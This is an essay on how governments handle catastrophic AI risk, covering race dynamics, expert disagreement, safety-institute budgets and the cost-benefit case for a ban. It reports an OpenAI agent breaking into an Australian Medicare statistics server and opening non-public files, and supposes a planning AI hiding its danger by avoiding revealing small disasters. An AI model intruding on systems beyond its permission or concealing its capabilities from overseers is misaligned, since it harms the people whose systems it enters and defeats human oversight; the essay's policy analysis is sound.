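Credit for preventing an AI catastrophe is as hard to trace as credit for preventing a pandemic. If a government delays a dangerous model, nobody can identify the people who would have died. If the model later proves safe, the lost sales and a foreign rival's lead will be obvious. An official who ordered the delay would then be in much the same position as Roselyne Bachelot with her unused masks.

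### What AI shares with neither threat

Unlike viruses or terrorist attacks, AI is a product that companies sell. Contractors profit from the response to terrorism, but AI companies profit from the source of the danger. Politicians also win votes from the growth and investment AI brings, and voters want its benefits. Nearly half of respondents to Anthropic's survey put curing disease among their top three hopes for AI, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

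Competition makes restraint harder. Suppose two countries each gain $200 billion a year by continuing to develop AI. Each country that continues adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $15 trillion. That added risk costs the country an expected $150 billion a year, so continuing leaves it $50 billion better off whatever the other does. But if both continue, each gains $200 billion and bears $300 billion in expected losses, which leaves each $100 billion a year worse off than if both had stopped.

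A treaty could solve this problem if the two countries agreed about the risk, but experts disagree far more about AI than about pandemics. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls that confidence premature, and many others think such a disaster is very unlikely.

The method that Cappelen and colleagues use shows how such large differences can arise. They describe four ways for humanity to survive: science hits a barrier, governments ban further development, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail:

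Chance of destruction = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Each f is the chance that one of the four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every f is 10 percent, the chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000. At 50 percent it is about 6 percent, and at 90 percent it is 66 percent. Two experts whose estimates of each f differ ninefold therefore differ more than 6,500-fold on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the survival stories.

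Such disagreement can prevent a treaty. If both countries in the example thought the added risk was only a tenth as large, each would expect to gain $170 billion a year when both continued, and neither would see a reason to stop.

Extinction would also leave no voters to punish politicians who failed to prevent it, whereas voters may resent paying for precautions if nothing happens. Leaders and their families would die too, which should give them a personal reason to act, but not an electoral one. This problem is specific to extinction, since most terrorist attacks, accidents and wars would leave plenty of survivors to vote.

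### A smaller disaster as a warning

A smaller disaster might make AI salient while there is still time to act, as SARS did for pandemics in Taiwan. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who want a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win one.

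A smaller disaster may well precede an AI catastrophe. If small disasters are ten times as common as the largest kind and all of them strike at random, the chance that a small one comes first is 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. But an AI that can plan might avoid a small disaster that would expose it. Warnings would then come mostly from terrorists, accidents and less capable systems whose attempts failed, and the most capable system might give no warning.

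People could also misread the warning. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable launches cyberattacks that intelligence agencies blame on human hackers, and then a plague that nobody connects with AI. Kraus finds this seriously implausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. Less extreme mistakes are easy to imagine. After a biological attack planned with AI, a government might pursue terrorists and restrict access to pathogen data, which could be worthwhile but would not make AI systems obey their makers. After an accident, a company might fix one fault and leave similar ones in place. A government can also respond to a shock by acting against the wrong target, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq, which had not carried out the 2001 attacks.

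Even a warning that people understand could come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safeguards tested on AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first AI that can, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus replies that they don't clearly explain why the break would be so sharp. If AI improves gradually, each generation's failures can help developers make the next one safer.

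The warning time needed also depends on the response. Congress took weeks to pass its aviation security law in 2001, but the international pandemic agreement is still not in force. A warning two years before a catastrophe might leave time for national laws, but probably not for a treaty.

Preventing accidents also conflicts with learning from them. Cappelen and colleagues note that anyone who relies on oversight to keep AI safe should try very hard to prevent accidents, but accidents might persuade the public to support a ban. Companies could reduce this conflict by publishing near misses, which can reveal a danger without killing anyone. However, near misses rarely alarm the public as much as deaths do, and a gradual loss of control might not produce even a near miss, because no single decision would look like a disaster.

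## How governments have responded to AI risk so far

No AI catastrophe had happened by December 2026, so governments were still acting on forecasts and small incidents, as they did with pandemics before 2020. The earlier cases suggest that governments would spend little on AI risk, and most of it on threats from a visible human enemy. The record fits the prediction of low spending well, but it fits the prediction about enemies only in part, because fear of an enemy has also made the United States less willing to restrain its own AI companies.

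### What the safety bodies cost

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests advanced AI models. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. That puts the British budget at roughly £60 million.

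Both sums are tiny compared with the budgets for older threats. In Britain, the Home Office's police settlement for 2025–26 gave counterterrorism policing more than £1 billion, and the government's 2023 biological security strategy put spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year.

| Country | Purpose | Year | Annual budget | Multiple of the AI body's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
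| United States | CAISSI | 2026 | $10 million | 1 |
| United States | Drugs, vaccines and tests for health emergencies | 2025 | $6.7 billion | 670 |
| United States | Transportation Security Administration | 2021 | Nearly $8 billion | Nearly 800 |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | 2026 | About £60 million | 1 |
| Britain | Counterterrorism policing | 2025–26 | Over £1 billion | Over 16 |
| Britain | Biological security | 2023 | About £1.5 billion | 25 |

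The TSA spends the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget in about eleven hours. A small budget does not necessarily mean neglect, because a government can make companies pay for safety through regulation, but the Trump administration has chosen not to. On 29 September 2026 it announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check companies' compliance with the accord.

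The American budget may grow. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for more money and noted that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $55 million for all its AI work in 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to raise CAISI's own funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, even though the administration wanted to cut NIST's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The extra $17 million would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster as expensive as COVID-19 by about one in a million.

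It is uncertain whether CAISSI could achieve even that. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre then stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

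The centre also has little legal protection. In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Counterterrorism programmes lasted longest when a permanent agency depended on them, so this bill may matter more than one year's funding increase.

### Whether the money follows an enemy

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud. The following month the institute opened a £5 million research fund for areas the government called critical to national security, "such as AI misuse".

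After the change of name, the institute continued to support work on AI that acts against its makers' wishes. Most of that work concerns a danger with no human adversary. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the same fund would support research on "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems", according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI act as intended. The project has more than £27 million, some of it from companies, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

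The larger sums came in October 2026, when Britain announced about £600 million of AI funding. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes it as largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items, which come to £415 million:

| Item | Amount | Main danger |
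|---|---|---|
| AI biosecurity, including a new laboratory | £165 million | Biological threats |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Several, including misuse and loss of control |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems | £70 million | Cyberattacks |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyberattacks |

About 70 percent of the £415 million is for biological and cyber defence. HM Treasury said the wider package would protect the country from "hostile threats", and the security minister spoke of people who want to use AI to do harm. This fits the idea that governments are more willing to fund protection against a threat when there is an enemy behind it.

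There are other explanations, however. Officials know how to look for a new pathogen or repair a faulty server, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI will obey its makers, so a government that wanted the most safety for its money might have made similar choices. These defences also don't reduce AI companies' sales. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic even offered the biosecurity laboratory access to their models worth up to £200 million.

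Most of the biosecurity money will be useful even if no terrorist ever uses AI to design a disease. The laboratory will look for biological threats, and £65 million will go on better surveillance and on medical countermeasures for dangerous pathogens. Britain is therefore paying for pandemic preparedness out of fear of AI, much as the United States did out of fear of bioterrorism after the anthrax letters. The American funding later shrank, and it is too early to know whether Britain's will.

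American officials mention China more than any other adversary. The request to enlarge CAISSI covered work on cyber, chemical and biological threats and on Chinese models, as well as American "technological and marketplace dominance", but did not mention loss of control. Export controls have received far more money. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which tries to keep advanced American chips out of China, received $235 million for 2026, a rise of 25 percent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. The rise alone, about $47 million, was more than four times CAISSI's budget. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the bureau $414.2 million to protect technology from "foreign adversaries". The bureau also controls many exports that have nothing to do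 with AI, so only part of its funding is a response to AI risk.

Competition with China also gives officials a reason not to restrain American AI. When an interviewer asked Vance in 2025 whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI, he answered, "I don't know," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He worried that China might not pause if the United States did.

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Less than three weeks later, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

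The stated purpose of the AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to keep America in the lead and improve Americans' lives, and it will consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Although putting an intelligence chief in charge resembles the response to terrorism, the task force's broad scope makes his appointment weak evidence that the government sees AI as an enemy, or even as mainly a security problem. The White House has since said that Trump also commissioned a report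 on AI's risks from a council of science advisers.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent made by OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password and reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's own account. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened both public and non-public files.

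OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Officials read the email the next day and alerted the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and texts to trace the delays and worries in Canberra.

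Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Ministers published OpenAI's email, and TechCrunch reported that the government would investigate whether the company had broken the law. OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

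This incident was easy to attribute because one company had made the agent and admitted what it had done. That made it possible to demand an apology and an investigation. But the Australians learned of the breach only because OpenAI told them. A company that feared punishment might have been slower to look for such breaches or report them.

The anger was mostly about the delay in reporting, which made up about 26 of the 84 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI took the other 58 or so to notice anything. A law requiring immediate disclosure would have removed the 26 days. Removing the rest would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better or Australia to monitor its servers better.

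It is too early to say which responses will last. As of November, the crackdown was still a plan. The rule requiring air passengers to take off their shoes also came years after the failed bombing that prompted it, but a terrorist trying to kill a planeload of people is far more frightening than a program that reads statistics.

The breach and other incidents seem to have had some influence abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links Britain's October package to growing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. In the United States, similar reports came before Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". Britain responded with more security research and the United States with more voluntary promises, the approaches each government already favoured.

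### Demand for stronger action

Some American politicians now want much more from the government. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems that show warning signs listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. According to Newsweek, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in early December.

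The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Analysts disagree about how much AI had to do with it. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue and predicts that it will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. But because the Democrats won by wide margins, a group's record may reflect which candidates it backed more than what voters thought of AI.

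Candidates who raised AI mostly talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In polls, too, far more people worry about such harms than give priority to the risk of extinction. A Congress that responds to these voters might regulate chatbots and data centres but do little about the worst risks. According to Transformer, strong legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

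### Small chances and drastic measures

Some people argue that governments should take drastic measures even if the chance of extinction is small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If humanity survives, at least 10 million billion people might live in the future, so lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

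Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 25 percent. An Axios column compares this to boarding a plane with the same odds of crashing. The comparison is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a country that stops developing AI gives up more than a passenger who skips a flight. It loses new medicines and economic growth, and may still suffer the disaster if another country continues.

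Yudkowsky's proposal is more drastic than either. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to the training of powerful AI, and said governments should be willing to use an air strike to destroy a data centre that broke the ban. He thinks disaster is almost certain without a halt, so his argument doesn't rest on a small chance. Critics have to dispute his estimate or show that the ban would fail.

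The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject drastic measures, partly because they think nobody can estimate the chance of extinction well enough to base policy on it. They argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). With no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, forecasters have only their own judgement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

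*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also argues that drastic intervention could make matters worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations, it argues, would concentrate power, create single points of failure and leave fewer outsiders able to study the technology and build defences. The paper instead favours making society resilient, so that it can withstand and recover from attacks and accidents whatever AI turns out to be like. Its proposals include stronger cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how people use AI.

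A simple formula separates these disagreements:

Net benefit = p × H × r − C

Here p is the chance of extinction without the measure, H is the harm, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes (negative if it increases the risk), and C is its cost. Suppose a ban on advanced AI costs the United States $5 trillion in total, and H is the value of about 340 million American lives at $6.5 million each, or $2,210 trillion. Valuing lives this way suits small risks better than the death of a whole country, and it leaves out foreigners and future generations, but it is enough to show how the argument works.

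| Effect of the ban on the risk | Net benefit if the chance is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half | −$4 trillion | $6 trillion | $106 trillion |
| Removes a twentieth | −$5 trillion | −$4 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Adds a twentieth | −$5 trillion | −$6 trillion | −$16 trillion |

If the ban removed half of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.45 percent. Someone who accepted the experts' estimate of 3 percent would therefore support it, while the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is just below the level that would justify it. Unlike the one percent doctrine, supporting such a ban at a chance of 1 percent does not require ignoring probability, because the harm is so large that weighing it by its probability can still favor the ban.

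But the bottom row shows why a high chance of extinction cannot settle the matter alone. If a ban would increase the risk, a higher starting chance only makes the ban worse. The same applies to Bostrom's enormous numbers, since a one in a billion chance that the ban itself leads to extinction would also mean a vast number of expected deaths. People who argue from a small chance of disaster are ignoring probability unless they also estimate how likely their measure is to work or backfire.

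Narayanan and Kapoor have to meet the same standard. A ban could make matters worse, but no one has a reliable way to estimate how likely that is either. The danger could be large even if none of the estimates can be trusted. A government that refused to act on any number might in practice treat the chance as zero, as insurers did with terrorism before 2001. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this mistake by supporting resilience, because many resilience measures are worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is very low. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, a $1 billion measure needs to remove only about 1/8,400 of the risk to justify its cost.

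The Medicare breach supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, since a more secure server would have stopped the AI agent just as it would have stopped a human hacker. Britain's spending on cyber defence and disease surveillance is also close to what they recommend. But resilience depends on surviving early failures and learning from them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually enough for that, while Yudkowsky thinks the first system able to defeat humanity may do so before anyone can correct the mistake.

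Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will do too much about AI risk, while their critics worry more about neglect. So far, neither the United States nor Britain has come close to a ban, and the United States has not even paid for a well-staffed testing centre. For now, governments are more likely to neglect inexpensive measures than to overuse them. But if an AI disaster killed thousands of people, that could change within weeks, and frightened governments might adopt costly measures without asking whether they would reduce the risk.
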